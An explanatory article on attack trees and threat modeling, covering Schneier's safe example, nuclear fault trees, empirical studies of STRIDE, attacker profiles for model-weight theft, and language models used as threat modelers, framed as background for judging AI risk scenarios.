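# Attack trees and threat modeling, and what they teach about judging AI risk scenarios

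## What attack trees and threat models are

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could reach a harmful goal, such as reading another person's encrypted mail. The goal sits at the top, and below it the analyst breaks it down into alternatives and steps until each step is small enough to judge on its own. Security engineers draw attack trees as part of threat modeling, in which they work out what in a system someone could attack, who would do it and how, so that defenders know where to focus their effort. Arguments about the dangers of AI often have the same stepwise form. A writer describes how a person could use an AI system to do harm, or how an AI system could escape human control, and readers have to judge whether the steps are plausible.

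The standard example of an attack tree, from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, starts from the goal of opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for the safe to be installed badly so that it opens easily later. To learn the combination, the attacker can either find it written down or get it from the owner. The ways to get it from the owner are threats, blackmail, bribery and eavesdropping. Eavesdropping works only if the attacker listens in on a conversation and the owner says the combination in it.

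The root of this tree is "Open the safe." A leaf is a step that the analyst does not break down any further, such as cutting the safe open, and this tree has nine of them. A node is an OR node if any one of its children is enough to achieve it. Every branching node in this tree is an OR node except eavesdropping, which is an AND node because the attacker needs both of its children.

To use the tree, Schneier marks every leaf "possible" or "impossible" and works upward. An OR node is possible if at least one of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. If the attacker can plant a microphone but can't make the owner recite the combination, eavesdropping is impossible. If the owner would take a bribe, "get the combination from the owner" is possible, and so are "learn the combination" above it and the root. Schneier's marks leave two possible attacks, bribing the owner and cutting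 open the safe, so the defender knows which two things to fix.

Each of those ways in is an attack path, a set of leaves that together suffice to reach the root. The interesting paths are the ones with nothing superfluous in them. (Someone who bribes the owner and also picks the lock has opened the safe, but the lock-picking was wasted effort.) Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, take the full collection of these minimal sets as the formal meaning of a tree. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the safe tree comes out as

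pick ∨ cut ∨ misinstall ∨ find note ∨ threaten ∨ blackmail ∨ bribe ∨ (listen ∧ owner says it)

which is eight minimal paths, seven of them a single leaf and one a pair. Real trees are less tidy. The number of minimal paths can grow exponentially with the number of nodes, and one node can serve several parents, since the same bribed employee might supply both a password and a door key. Strictly speaking many attack trees are therefore not trees at all, though the name has stuck.

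### Secure from whom?

Schneier complained in 1999 that people called products "secure" without saying against whom or for how long. With an attack tree, an analyst instead asks what exactly someone would have to do to attack the product and who could do it, which is easier to answer than "is this secure?"

Schneier's larger example, the e-mail encryption program PGP, shows how far this change of question can shift attention. PGP users at the time argued about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. In a tree with the root "read a message encrypted with PGP", breaking the encryption is one branch among many. An attacker could also record the victim's keystrokes, photograph the screen while the victim reads the message, or tamper with the program on the victim's hard drive, all of which are much easier than breaking the key. Doubling the key length makes the encryption harder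 to break but does not affect these easier attacks.

Whether an attack is possible depends on who the attacker is. Organized criminals have money and will risk prison. Bored graduate students who study a system's security usually will not commit crimes, so a defender who worries only about them can rule out bribery and blackmail, which closes one of the two open paths on the safe tree. Security engineers record these assumptions in an attacker profile, which lists the skill, money, access, time and risk tolerance they expect the attacker to have. Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998) built a method on such profiles in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*. They describe the likely adversaries by resources, access and risk tolerance, list the system's vulnerabilities over its life cycle, and compare the two lists. A weakness needs no countermeasure if no plausible adversary has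 both the means and the wish to exploit it.

Salter and colleagues offered a complete procedure for securing a system. Later practitioners use the attack tree more modestly, as one tool within threat modeling. Adam Shostack's chapter *Attack Trees* (2014), in a threat modeling textbook, describes trees as a building block that engineers can use to find threats, to sort threats found by other means, or both. The chapter offers trees as an alternative to STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types.

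### From missiles and reactors to computers

The AND/OR diagram came to security from safety engineering. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced the fault tree in 1961 while working on ballistic missiles. A fault tree has a system failure at its root, say "the cooling system does not start", and traces it back through AND and OR nodes to basic causes such as a stuck valve or a dead battery.

Nuclear engineers had wanted a method like this for years. General Electric ran the US government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, and in 1953 its statistics director at the site proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, studying each one separately, and combining the results into a probability. The company realized within eight months that it could not get realistic numbers, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear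 Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both reactors and statistics.

The first full-scale attempt was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Nobody could measure the risk directly, because none of the roughly 50 commercial plants then running in the United States had ever had a major release of radioactivity. Rasmussen's team built the risk up from parts, using fault trees together with event trees. Whereas a fault tree works backward, an event tree works forward from one event, such as a burst pipe that drains the cooling water. It branches at each thing that might happen next, such as whether the emergency cooling works and whether the containment building holds. Each branch has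 a probability, which fault trees can supply by calculating how likely each safety system is to fail.

The study put the chance that a given member of the public would die in a reactor accident in a given year at one in five billion, and it drew heavy criticism. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), an outside review, judged the method sound but found that the study understated its own uncertainty. The reviewers could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC disowned the study's executive summary, and two months later a reactor core partly melted in the accident at Three Mile Island. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, points out in *The Reactor Safety Study* that the 1975 team had named small coolant leaks and operator errors as important contributors to meltdown risk, and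 Three Mile Island involved both. So the trees had been more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

Computer security took up the idea in the 1990s. The 2013 survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, traces attack trees back to Weiss, who published a "threat logic tree" for gaining administrator rights on a UNIX computer in 1991, and to Amoroso's "threat trees" of 1994. Some of the early work probably never reached the public. According to *Attack Tree Origins*, a page by Amenaza Technologies, which sells attack-tree software, Amoroso first met such trees on a project with colleagues from the defense and intelligence communities. The 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues came out of a working group sponsored by the National Security Agency. Kordy and colleagues credit that paper with the first use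 of the name "attack trees", though Schneier had already used it in a patent application in December 1996. Schneier's 1999 article made the idea popular.

By 2013 Kordy and colleagues had counted more than 30 related methods, many of which add defenses, timing or probabilities to the basic tree. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) reports that industry has applied attack trees to voting schemes, the electricity supply and fraud at cash machines. Attack trees and fault trees have also begun to merge again. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) combines failures, attacks and countermeasures in a single model.

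### Parts fail, attackers choose

Budde and colleagues give one mathematical definition that covers both basic fault trees and basic attack trees, and illustrate it with a wooden gate. In the fault tree, the gate can give way because its planks rot, or because its hinges are iron, the air is damp and enough time passes. In the attack tree, it can give way because someone breaks the planks, or because the hinges are brittle and the intruder has a crowbar and is strong enough to use it. Both diagrams have the same structure, in which the gate gives way if one leaf occurs or if three others occur together.

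Leaves come about differently in accidents and in attacks. Planks rot regardless of the state of the hinges, and engineers can learn from records how long each usually lasts. The probability that the gate fails therefore combines the probabilities of all the causes, and every extra cause adds a little. An intruder, by contrast, looks the gate over and picks the most promising way in, so analysts of attack trees tend to look for the attacker's best option. Budde and colleagues add that the probability of a single attack step is very hard to know.

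The choice matters even more at an AND node. Suppose a reactor melts down only if the main pump and two backups fail together, and the three have no common weakness. That will rarely happen by chance, but a saboteur can disable all three on purpose. An analyst can list the steps a saboteur would have to take without knowing how likely an attempt is. The Reactor Safety Study did not calculate the risk of sabotage. Lewis and colleagues, who severely criticized much else in the study, approved of this omission because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence, though they still called sabotage an important issue.

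### Finding a path and finding none

If an analyst finds an attack path on which every leaf is possible, the attack is feasible, even if the analyst missed other routes. This conclusion can be wrong only if the analyst has misjudged the path itself. A leaf marked "possible" may not be, or the steps may be possible singly but not together. On the safe tree, for example, eavesdropping works only if the attacker is listening when the owner says the combination, and a plain AND node does not record timing. (Some of the extended methods in the survey by Kordy and colleagues add AND nodes with a fixed order.) The same attacker or group must also be able to manage every step. Showing that an attack is feasible does not show that anyone will carry it out.

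Suppose the owner of the safe buys one that nobody can cut and stops taking bribes. All eight paths now contain an impossible leaf, so the root becomes "impossible". But an attacker could still wait until the owner opens the safe and then step in. This attack is a missing branch, a real way of reaching the goal that Schneier's tree leaves out. Checking the marks or the logic would not reveal it, because both are correct. In the article, Schneier calls the safe tree incomplete, invites readers to think of more attacks, and warns that there is always a chance of having forgotten one.

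One example can show that an attack exists, but finding no path in the tree doesn't show that the system is safe unless the tree covers every route, including those nobody has thought of yet.

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley finds the same asymmetry throughout computer security. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because it may have a weakness nobody has found. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, which does not prove the password good. The claim that the password is bad can't be refuted either, because a break-in could always come next year. Threat modeling does not solve this problem. Engineers can turn a threat model into a list of security goals and verify that the system meets every one, but an attacker who uses a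 method outside the model can still get in. Mathematical proofs of security are valuable, but they rest on assumptions about what the attacker cannot do, and they hold only as long as those assumptions do.

Searching for an attack path and finding none is evidence of security, and the evidence gets stronger the harder people have looked. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories as the philosopher Karl Popper described them, which people keep and refine as long as they survive attempts to refute them. Lewis and colleagues took a similarly practical view of reactors. They thought it "conceptually impossible" for such trees to be mathematically complete, so they asked instead for reasonable assurance that the analysts' omissions were small. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. In the three years since the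 study, nobody had shown a new accident sequence to be that important, though some of the reviewers admitted they still worried that one would turn up.

That standard suits accidents better than attacks. If analysts overlook a rare accident sequence, their estimate of the total probability is still nearly right, because the sequence would have added only its own small probability. But an attacker who discovers an overlooked path can use it every time. Overlooking an attack path is harmless only if the attacker lacks the means to use it, and analysts can't check that for a path they haven't thought of.

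## Describing the system and listing the threats

Choosing a good root for an attack tree takes preparation. Threat modelers name the asset, meaning whatever is worth protecting, and write down their assumptions about the system. They decide which attackers to consider and draw how data moves through the system before they list threats. In practice, teams go back and forth between these tasks. Mistakes in the early ones are still serious, because an analyst who has assumed that a danger doesn't exist will not look for it later.

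*Finding Security Threats That Matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, studies, for example, a system at a large truck maker for updating a truck's software without a visit to a workshop. A driver or technician downloads the new software with a phone app, connects the phone to a Wi-Fi dongle in the truck, and installs the software on one of the truck's control units, the small computers that run its parts.

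### Assets and assumptions

The main asset here is the software. Security engineers usually distinguish between protecting its confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), integrity (outsiders cannot change it) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). In their worked example, Tuma and colleagues rate integrity as a high priority and the other two as low. A rival who reads an update might learn something useful, but someone who changes it could interfere with a moving truck. The rating suggests "install altered software on a truck" as a root for an attack tree.

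Assumptions determine which threats are worth considering. If the analysts assume that the app and the manufacturer's servers prove their identities to each other and encrypt everything they exchange, they can skip attacks in which someone impersonates the download server. They still have to consider a fake dongle or a fake control unit, because the assumption does not cover the last part of the path into the truck.

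A single assumption can add threats to the list or remove them. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), students analyzed a newspaper's online publishing system. One team assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which ruled out some ways of knocking it offline. Another assumed that other systems shared the same storage, which added ways for information to leak. The researchers accepted both because the teams had written them down and justified them. Others can't check an assumption that nobody recorded, and at the truck maker, one of the two teams agreed on some of its assumptions aloud without ever writing them down.

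### Attacker profiles

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the think tank RAND, gives unusually detailed profiles of attackers at five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
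|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | several days | up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for an opportunity | 1 | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | several months | up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state hacking group | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

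The levels describe operations rather than organizations, so the same intelligence agency can be rated OC4 for a routine job and OC5 for one of its top priorities.

Nevo and colleagues also list 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing or blackmailing staff, and estimate how feasible each is for attackers of different capacities. Salter and colleagues proposed the same kind of matching in 1998, but here the attacker profiles include numbers and the list of attacks is long. A company that wants to keep out crime syndicates can look up which attacks are within reach of OC3 and defend against those. The estimates are expert judgments, so their accuracy depends on how well the experts understand what a team with a million dollars can do.

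### Drawing the system

Next, the analysts draw a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. Processes are running programs, such as the phone app. Data stores hold information, such as the manufacturer's collection of truck software. External entities are users and outside parties, such as the driver. Data flows are the arrows along which information moves between the others. The main route through the truck system looks like this:

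software store → download service → ┃ → phone app → Wi-Fi dongle → control unit

The heavy line is a trust boundary, where data passes between parts that the analysts trust to different degrees. The manufacturer runs everything to the left of the line. The phone on the right belongs to someone else, and a request that seems to come from a driver's phone might come from a thief's. These crossings therefore deserve the closest look. Tuma and colleagues found many of the most serious threats in their studies there, and they suggest that analysts work from the outside in.

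The analysts have to decide how much detail to draw. They often start by drawing the whole system as one process, surrounded by its users, and then split that process into parts. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, students drew 14 elements on average in the first two years. In the third year, when the system also had some security features, they drew 47, and the analysis took nearly three times as long.

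A data flow diagram can also miss threats that involve people, because it maps the movement of data. A server engineer vulnerable to blackmail appears in it only if the analyst thinks to include them.

### Three ways to list threats

With the diagram in hand, many analysts turn to STRIDE, which comes from Microsoft. Applied to the truck, its six threat types might look like this:

- Spoofing: someone logs in to the app as another driver.
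- Tampering: someone alters the software on its way to the dongle.
- Repudiation: a driver changes the truck's speed limiter and can later deny it.
- Information disclosure: a rival copies the software.
- Denial of service: someone jams the Wi-Fi so that no update gets through.
- Elevation of privilege: a driver obtains the rights of a technician.

In the element-by-element version of STRIDE, the analyst goes through each element of the diagram and looks up which threat types apply to it. For external entities, these are spoofing and repudiation. For data flows and data stores, they are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. All six types apply to processes.

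The 14-element diagrams of the newspaper system contain about 47 combinations of an element and a threat type. The students' handbook listed several concrete threats for most combinations, so a team that went through them all would have ended up with 214 threats on average. Analysts therefore treat similar elements as one. If a team notes that someone could eavesdrop on one unencrypted data flow, it doesn't have to repeat the point for the others.

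In the interaction-by-interaction version, the analyst considers two elements that communicate and the data that passes between them. For the truck, one interaction is the phone app sending software to the dongle. This version has a larger reference table, and the standard textbook recommends it for experts.

An analyst can also start from what attackers have done before. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behavior in real intrusions, organized by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting in, stealing passwords or copying data out. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as sending an employee a fraudulent e-mail. The analyst goes through the techniques and considers which would work against the system at hand. Each technique has worked somewhere, so nobody has to argue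 that it is possible in principle. This is part of ATT&CK's appeal to researchers who model AI-assisted attacks.

Catalogues and checklists are less help with new kinds of system. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three threat modeling methods for generative AI on a small company's software, which uses language models to read customers' e-mails and write market reports. They compared the results with a list of ten common dangers that security practitioners keep for such systems. The three methods identified different threats. They were little help with dangers from suppliers, such as a pre-trained model that someone has tampered with, or dangers involving people, such as staff who rely too much on a model's output.

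The remaining approach is to work back from the attacker's goal, as Schneier did with the safe, and consider any way of reaching it, even if it isn't in a diagram or catalogue. Nevo and colleagues did much the same for the theft of model weights.

STRIDE is most useful for a new design that has a diagram but no history of attacks, and for teams that need prompting because they have little security experience. A catalogue is better for a running system made of common parts, where the defenders want to know if they could stop the techniques attackers already use. Working back from a goal makes most sense if one outcome is far worse than the rest, or if an attack could combine software with burglary and bribery. But this approach misses any harm that nobody has thought of as a goal. An analyst who works through every element with STRIDE has a better chance of coming across such a harm.

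This advice is based on how the methods work, because there are few experiments to draw on. Scandariato and colleagues mention one by Opdahl and Sindre, in which 63 students looked for threats with either attack trees or misuse cases. Misuse cases describe how someone could abuse each function of a system. The students seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but the experimenters did not check whether the threats were valid.

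### How many threats people find

Researchers know more about STRIDE. Scandariato and colleagues ran the first quantitative study of it. Over two years, 41 computer science master's students in 10 teams analyzed the newspaper system. They had 7.5 hours of lectures beforehand, while practitioners at Microsoft reportedly got at most two hours of training. The students received about 50 pages of documentation and a handbook with 12 trees of typical threats. They started in a four-hour lab session, finished at home over about ten days, and knew that such projects made up about half their grade.

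Two experts marked the reports. They counted a threat as valid if it matched a leaf of the handbook's trees, was possible under the team's assumptions, and came with a realistic description. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were valid (precision), but a team reported only 36% of the known valid threats (recall). The average team reported 21 valid threats and 5 invalid ones, and missed 39.

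The teams found 1.8 valid threats per person-hour, or 0.9 counting the time they spent writing the threats up.

Recall varied widely between the teams. One team found 53 valid threats and missed 2, and another found 38 and missed 22. The other eight had an average recall of about 0.25, and the weakest of them found 8 threats and missed 52. The hours a team put in had no clear relation to how many valid threats it found, but teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more. Most students thought the method was easy or of normal difficulty, and they had little idea how much they had missed, which fits what psychologists know about how people overlook omissions.

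In the third year, 16 students in 4 teams analyzed a version of the system that already controlled who could log in and what each user could do. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, close to the earlier results. The rate fell to 0.5 valid threats per hour, perhaps because the diagrams were much larger. This is a rough check, with only four teams and one expert marking, but it suggests that the low recall was less likely to be a quirk of the first version of the system.

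The experts measured recall against the handbook's fixed catalogue, so a real threat outside the catalogue could not count as missed. If there were any such threats, true recall was even lower. If a team had found one, the experts would have marked it invalid, which would make precision look worse than it was. The students missed nearly two thirds of the applicable threats even though they had the catalogue in front of them while they worked.

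However, the study counted every leaf equally, so it does not show how many serious threats the teams missed. Some of the missed threats may not have mattered much. The experts saw no particular threat that everyone forgot. They had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the students, especially for denial of service, where the teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found.

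Invalid threats were most common under repudiation, where the teams reported about as many invalid threats as valid ones. Many were too vague for the experts to judge, because the students had named something bad that could happen without describing the actions that would cause it. So "invalid" did not always mean that the experts had shown a threat to be impossible.

The exercise still seems to have improved the students' thinking. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams wrote down how the system should check who its users are and what they may do. All four assumed that users would somehow prove their identity. Afterward they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that time out, and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real newspaper. They had also started to plan for protections failing. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have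 come from looking at the system a second time.

### Comparing versions of STRIDE

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) compared the two versions of STRIDE in an experiment with 110 students. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs and analyzed a home monitoring system in about two hours.

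| | Element by element | Interaction by interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, 2018 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Precision, 2022 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Valid threats per hour, 2018 | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Valid threats per hour, 2022 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

The element-by-element version did slightly better in 2018 and slightly worse in 2022, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two versions were equally good, within half a threat per hour and five percentage points of precision, and could not show that they were. Twenty-two teams were too few to settle the question, given how much their results varied. One team reported 63 of the 135 invalid threats in its group, mainly because it listed threat types without describing any threat. The original study did find a significant difference in recall, but the replication did not measure recall.

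The results cast some doubt on the textbook's advice that the interaction-by-interaction version is for experts, because beginners did no worse with it and liked it better.

How a team chooses where to look may matter more. In ordinary STRIDE, analysts list all the threats they can find and rank them at the end, after spending hours on threats they will discard. Tuma and colleagues compared this with a "risk-first" technique called eSTRIDE, in which a team rates the assets before looking for threats. The team then follows each important asset through the diagram from source to destination and considers only the threat types that could harm it. For example, if only the integrity of the truck software matters, the team can skip denial of service. eSTRIDE partly resembles working back from a goal, since the analysts decide early which harms they care about.

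The researchers ran the comparison at the truck maker, whose staff knew security well, and at a smaller company that tests self-driving technology, whose staff did not. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system.

| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, risk-first | Self-driving company, STRIDE | Self-driving company, risk-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
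| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Invalid threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |

In both companies, the risk-first team found at least twice as many high-priority threats, but it did not find them any sooner. It found a similar number of valid threats per hour.

This evidence is promising but thin. Each company had only one team per technique, so one skilled member could account for much of the difference, and at the truck maker the risk-first team had an extra member. The researchers had invented eSTRIDE, and they decided which threats were valid and which were high-priority, though they checked unclear cases with the companies. The evidence is somewhat stronger because the results pointed the same way in two quite different companies.

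At the truck maker, the risk-first team also worked out attack scenarios in more detail and talked more about whether they were feasible. The STRIDE team missed four high-priority threats because it could not find a way to carry them out. Again, most of its invalid threats (13 of 15) were ones the researchers lacked the information to judge. Spelling out how an attack would work seems to help the team find it and other people check it.

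Detail also caused problems. Talk about feasibility often drifted into guesses about how likely an attack was, and the team got stuck on single threats, which the researchers call "analysis paralysis". Detail can't fully explain why the risk-first team did better, because the teams at the self-driving company said little about feasibility and the risk-first team still had the better results.

Even two competent teams produce quite different lists. At the truck maker, only 6 of the 19 valid threats appeared on both lists, and at the self-driving company, only 14 of 58 did. Every team therefore missed many of the valid threats, and a company can get a fuller list by having two teams work separately and then combining their results.

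### What organizations do

Threat modeling is looser in practice than in experiments. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security staff from seven large organizations in fields such as finance, energy and transport in 2022 and 2023. The Dutch government's cybersecurity center paid for the study and supplied the contacts, and the researchers asked for people who did threat modeling themselves, so the interviews probably describe better practice than the average organization's.

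Most of the organizations that develop software used data flow diagrams and STRIDE, but few people worked through the table of diagram elements and threat types. Teams used STRIDE's six threat types to start a discussion, and usually stopped when they ran out of ideas or had covered the whole diagram. Documentation was often missing or out of date when teams began, and some interviewees resented spending the start of a session on getting the diagram right. One interviewee said that many people never talk about who the attacker is.

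Nearly all the interviewees agreed that teams should revise a threat model as the system changes, but teams rarely did. Security staff were busy with a backlog of important systems already in use, where a design flaw is hard to fix. The interviewees still valued threat modeling, often more for the habits it taught developers than for the list of threats. In one case, an analysis done during the purchase of a system later prevented a ransomware attack.

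*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which many organizations report that they skip threat modeling or reserve it for their most critical systems.

### Language models as threat modelers

Because time and experts are scarce, this is an obvious job for AI. Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built a system in which several language-model agents divide the work. One agent reads a program's source code and describes the system. Another writes threats in a fixed form that names the actor, the actor's access, the action and its consequences. This form makes it harder to be as vague as the students were. Other agents build an attack tree for each threat, match its steps to techniques in catalogues such as ATT&CK, and propose defenses. Human experts can correct the results at three points.

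The researchers tried the system on seven applications, including one for health data and one for booking travel. It produced about 12 threats and 240 attack steps for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threats, trees and defenses scored between 0.63 and 0.68 for quality. The system was much worse at matching attack steps to techniques, and only 29 percent of its matches were defensible. A smaller program did this matching by picking the technique whose description most resembled the attack step. When the researchers gave the whole job to the main language model in a single request, 63 percent of its matches were defensible, so the smaller program was the bottleneck.

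The single request matched or beat the team of agents on the quality of individual items, though the agents covered a wider range. These scores came mainly from other language models, with some review by human experts. They don't measure recall, because the threats on a list can be well written and plausible even when the worst one is missing.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which tested language models on the related job of analyzing reports about attackers, found similar results. The models took over much of the analysts' work but still had trouble matching behavior to ATT&CK techniques. They also struggled to select relevant reports without missing some or including too many irrelevant ones.

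Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, set a narrower task. They gave eight small language models descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE types applied to each. The best result was a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.79. One of the smallest models reached perfect recall in one test by choosing 29 of the 30 possible answers, which is useless, so recall means little without precision. Extra training on security or telecommunications texts did not reliably help. These models have at most 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The task also tested only how well the models classify threats already identified, which is a different skill from finding them.

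None of these tests gave a leading model and a team of human experts the same system and counted the threats each one missed. Most of the student teams found only about a quarter of the threats listed in a handbook they had in front of them, so a model could find more of the threats than they did and still miss a large part of the list.

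## Building the tree

With a list of threats in hand, an analyst can start building attack trees. Schneier gives a short procedure:

1. Identify the attacker's possible goals and start a separate tree for each.
2. Think of every attack that would achieve the goal and add it underneath.
3. Do the same for each new node, and continue down the tree.
4. Give the tree to someone else, who adds whatever they can think of.
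5. Repeat as necessary, perhaps over several months.

In steps 2 and 3 the analyst also has to decide whether the children of a node are alternatives (OR) or joint steps (AND).

The first branches under the root can be hard to choose, so Shostack suggests some standard ones, such as getting physical access to a system, subverting its software or subverting a person. When the tree looks finished, the analyst goes back to each node and asks if there is another way it could happen. If a defense already blocks an attack, Shostack recommends marking the node instead of deleting it, so that later readers can see that someone considered the attack and can test whether the defense works.

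Passing the tree on is important because even competent analysts think of different threats, as the two teams at the truck maker did. But it may be better for one person to arrange the results. Shostack describes a project on threats to US elections in which the team collected problems from the literature, brainstorming and its own research, and individuals then organized them into trees. An attempt to sort them as a group, with a facilitator, failed.

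Specialists can work on separate branches of a large system's tree in parallel, and they can reuse finished trees. For example, Schneier's tree for reading a message sent between two computers includes the whole PGP and safe trees as branches. Whoever builds the larger tree needs only the values at the roots of the smaller ones.

### A tree for stealing a customer database

Suppose a company wants to protect its customer database. Administrators log in with a password and a second factor, such as a code on their phone, and the disks in the office are encrypted. A first tree might look like this:

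- Get a copy of the customer database (OR)
  - Route A: log in as an administrator (AND)
    - Learn an administrator's password
    - Defeat the second login factor
  - Route B: bribe an employee
  - Route C: take the data from the office (AND)
    - Break into the office
    - Decrypt a stolen disk

The tree has five leaves, which do not have costs yet, and three routes to the root. Like the safe tree, it is incomplete.

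The labels in brackets specify how a node's own children combine. Shostack shows how easily an outline becomes ambiguous without such a rule. In one version of a tree for attacking voting machines, "and" follows "gather knowledge", and readers can't tell whether it connects that node to the next one or joins the two items below it.

### How small the leaves should be

Schneier's procedure has no rule for when to stop. In their survey, Kordy and colleagues describe leaves as actions that people can easily understand and quantify. Unlike "hack the company", "break into the office" meets this standard, because the company can ask a burglary expert about it or hire someone to try.

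If a leaf is too coarse, the analyst has to give one answer to several questions. "Defeat the second login factor" may already be too coarse. If the second factor is a code sent by text message, an attacker could steal the phone, persuade the phone company to transfer the number, or trick the administrator into reading out the code. An expert who thinks only of stealing the phone will rate the leaf as harder than it is. A coarse leaf can also hide steps that must all succeed. "Bribe an employee" leaves out that the employee must also be able to reach the database and copy it unnoticed.

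Leaves that are too fine cause different problems. Splitting a step into "learn the password" and "type the password" adds a node but doesn't change any decision. Each extra leaf needs its own estimate and makes the main routes harder to see. Shostack advises fitting each tree or branch on one page. Very small steps also tend to depend on details of the current system, so the tree goes out of date sooner. A reasonable rule is to split a leaf if its parts differ in difficulty, in who could do them, or in which defense would stop them.

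Published trees vary a lot in this respect. In *A Manual for Attack Trees*, a master's thesis at the University of Twente, Sonderen (2019) compared 60 trees from the research literature, which averaged 23.7 nodes. A typical tree starts with OR nodes that lead from the goal to specific attacks. The attacks then split into steps that are all required, and some trees also list alternative ways of doing each step. All 60 trees included attacks, but only 72% broke them into steps and 45% listed alternatives for the steps. Sonderen found it hard to tell whether some of the lowest nodes were specific attacks or categories that the author had not yet split.

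Sonderen turned these patterns into a manual and tested it on people who knew the systems they were analyzing. They built trees first with only basic instructions and then with the manual. With the manual, they discovered more attacks, and other people found their trees easier to understand. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the participants had already built a tree before using the manual.

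### When two trees mean the same thing

Two analysts can draw the same attacks quite differently. In 2005, Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, gave trees a precise meaning that makes it possible to compare them. They treat a tree as a set of attacks, and each attack as a multiset of leaf actions, which is a collection that can contain the same action more than once. The set is easy to work out from the bottom up:

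- A leaf stands for a single attack, consisting of that one action.
- An OR node stands for all the attacks of all its children.
- An AND node stands for every combination that takes one attack from each child and merges them.

The customer database tree therefore means these three attacks:

- {learn password, defeat second factor}
- {bribe employee}
- {break into office, decrypt disk}

Suppose another analyst separates attacks over the network from attacks in person by putting routes B and C under a new OR node called "attack in person". The tree now has an extra level, but it still represents the same three attacks, so it is equivalent to the first.

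A third analyst moves "defeat the second login factor" up the tree, so that an attacker must do this and also either learn the password or bribe an employee. This changes the possible attacks to {defeat second factor, learn password} and {defeat second factor, bribe employee}. A bribed employee is now no use to an attacker who can't also defeat the second factor. The analysts disagree about the company's security, and they can discover this by comparing their lists of attacks.

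Mauw and Oostdijk also give two rules for redrawing a tree without changing its meaning. If a joint step itself consists of joint steps, the analyst can move those up a level. If a joint step has alternatives, the analyst can make a separate copy of the AND node for each one. Suppose an attacker can learn the password by tricking the administrator or by guessing. Then

(trick ∨ guess) ∧ second factor = (trick ∧ second factor) ∨ (guess ∧ second factor)

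which works like multiplying out brackets in ordinary algebra. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that these rules, used in either direction, can turn any tree into any equivalent one. Applying them as far as possible produces a flat list of attacks. Their own example, a tree for getting a free lunch, comes down to six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window.

Whether repeated actions should count depends on the question. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an attacker who has to open three doors with the same key. Having three doors instead of one doesn't change whether the attack is feasible, but it makes the attack take longer. The minimal paths that Budde and colleagues use leave out repeats and superfluous steps, which suits questions of feasibility. Multisets keep them, so they can also be used to add up time or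 money.

### Adding order and defenses

A multiset does not record the order of the steps. On route C, the burglar has to take the disk before anyone can decrypt it. On route A, an attacker could steal the administrator's phone before or after learning the password. A plain AND node looks the same for both routes.

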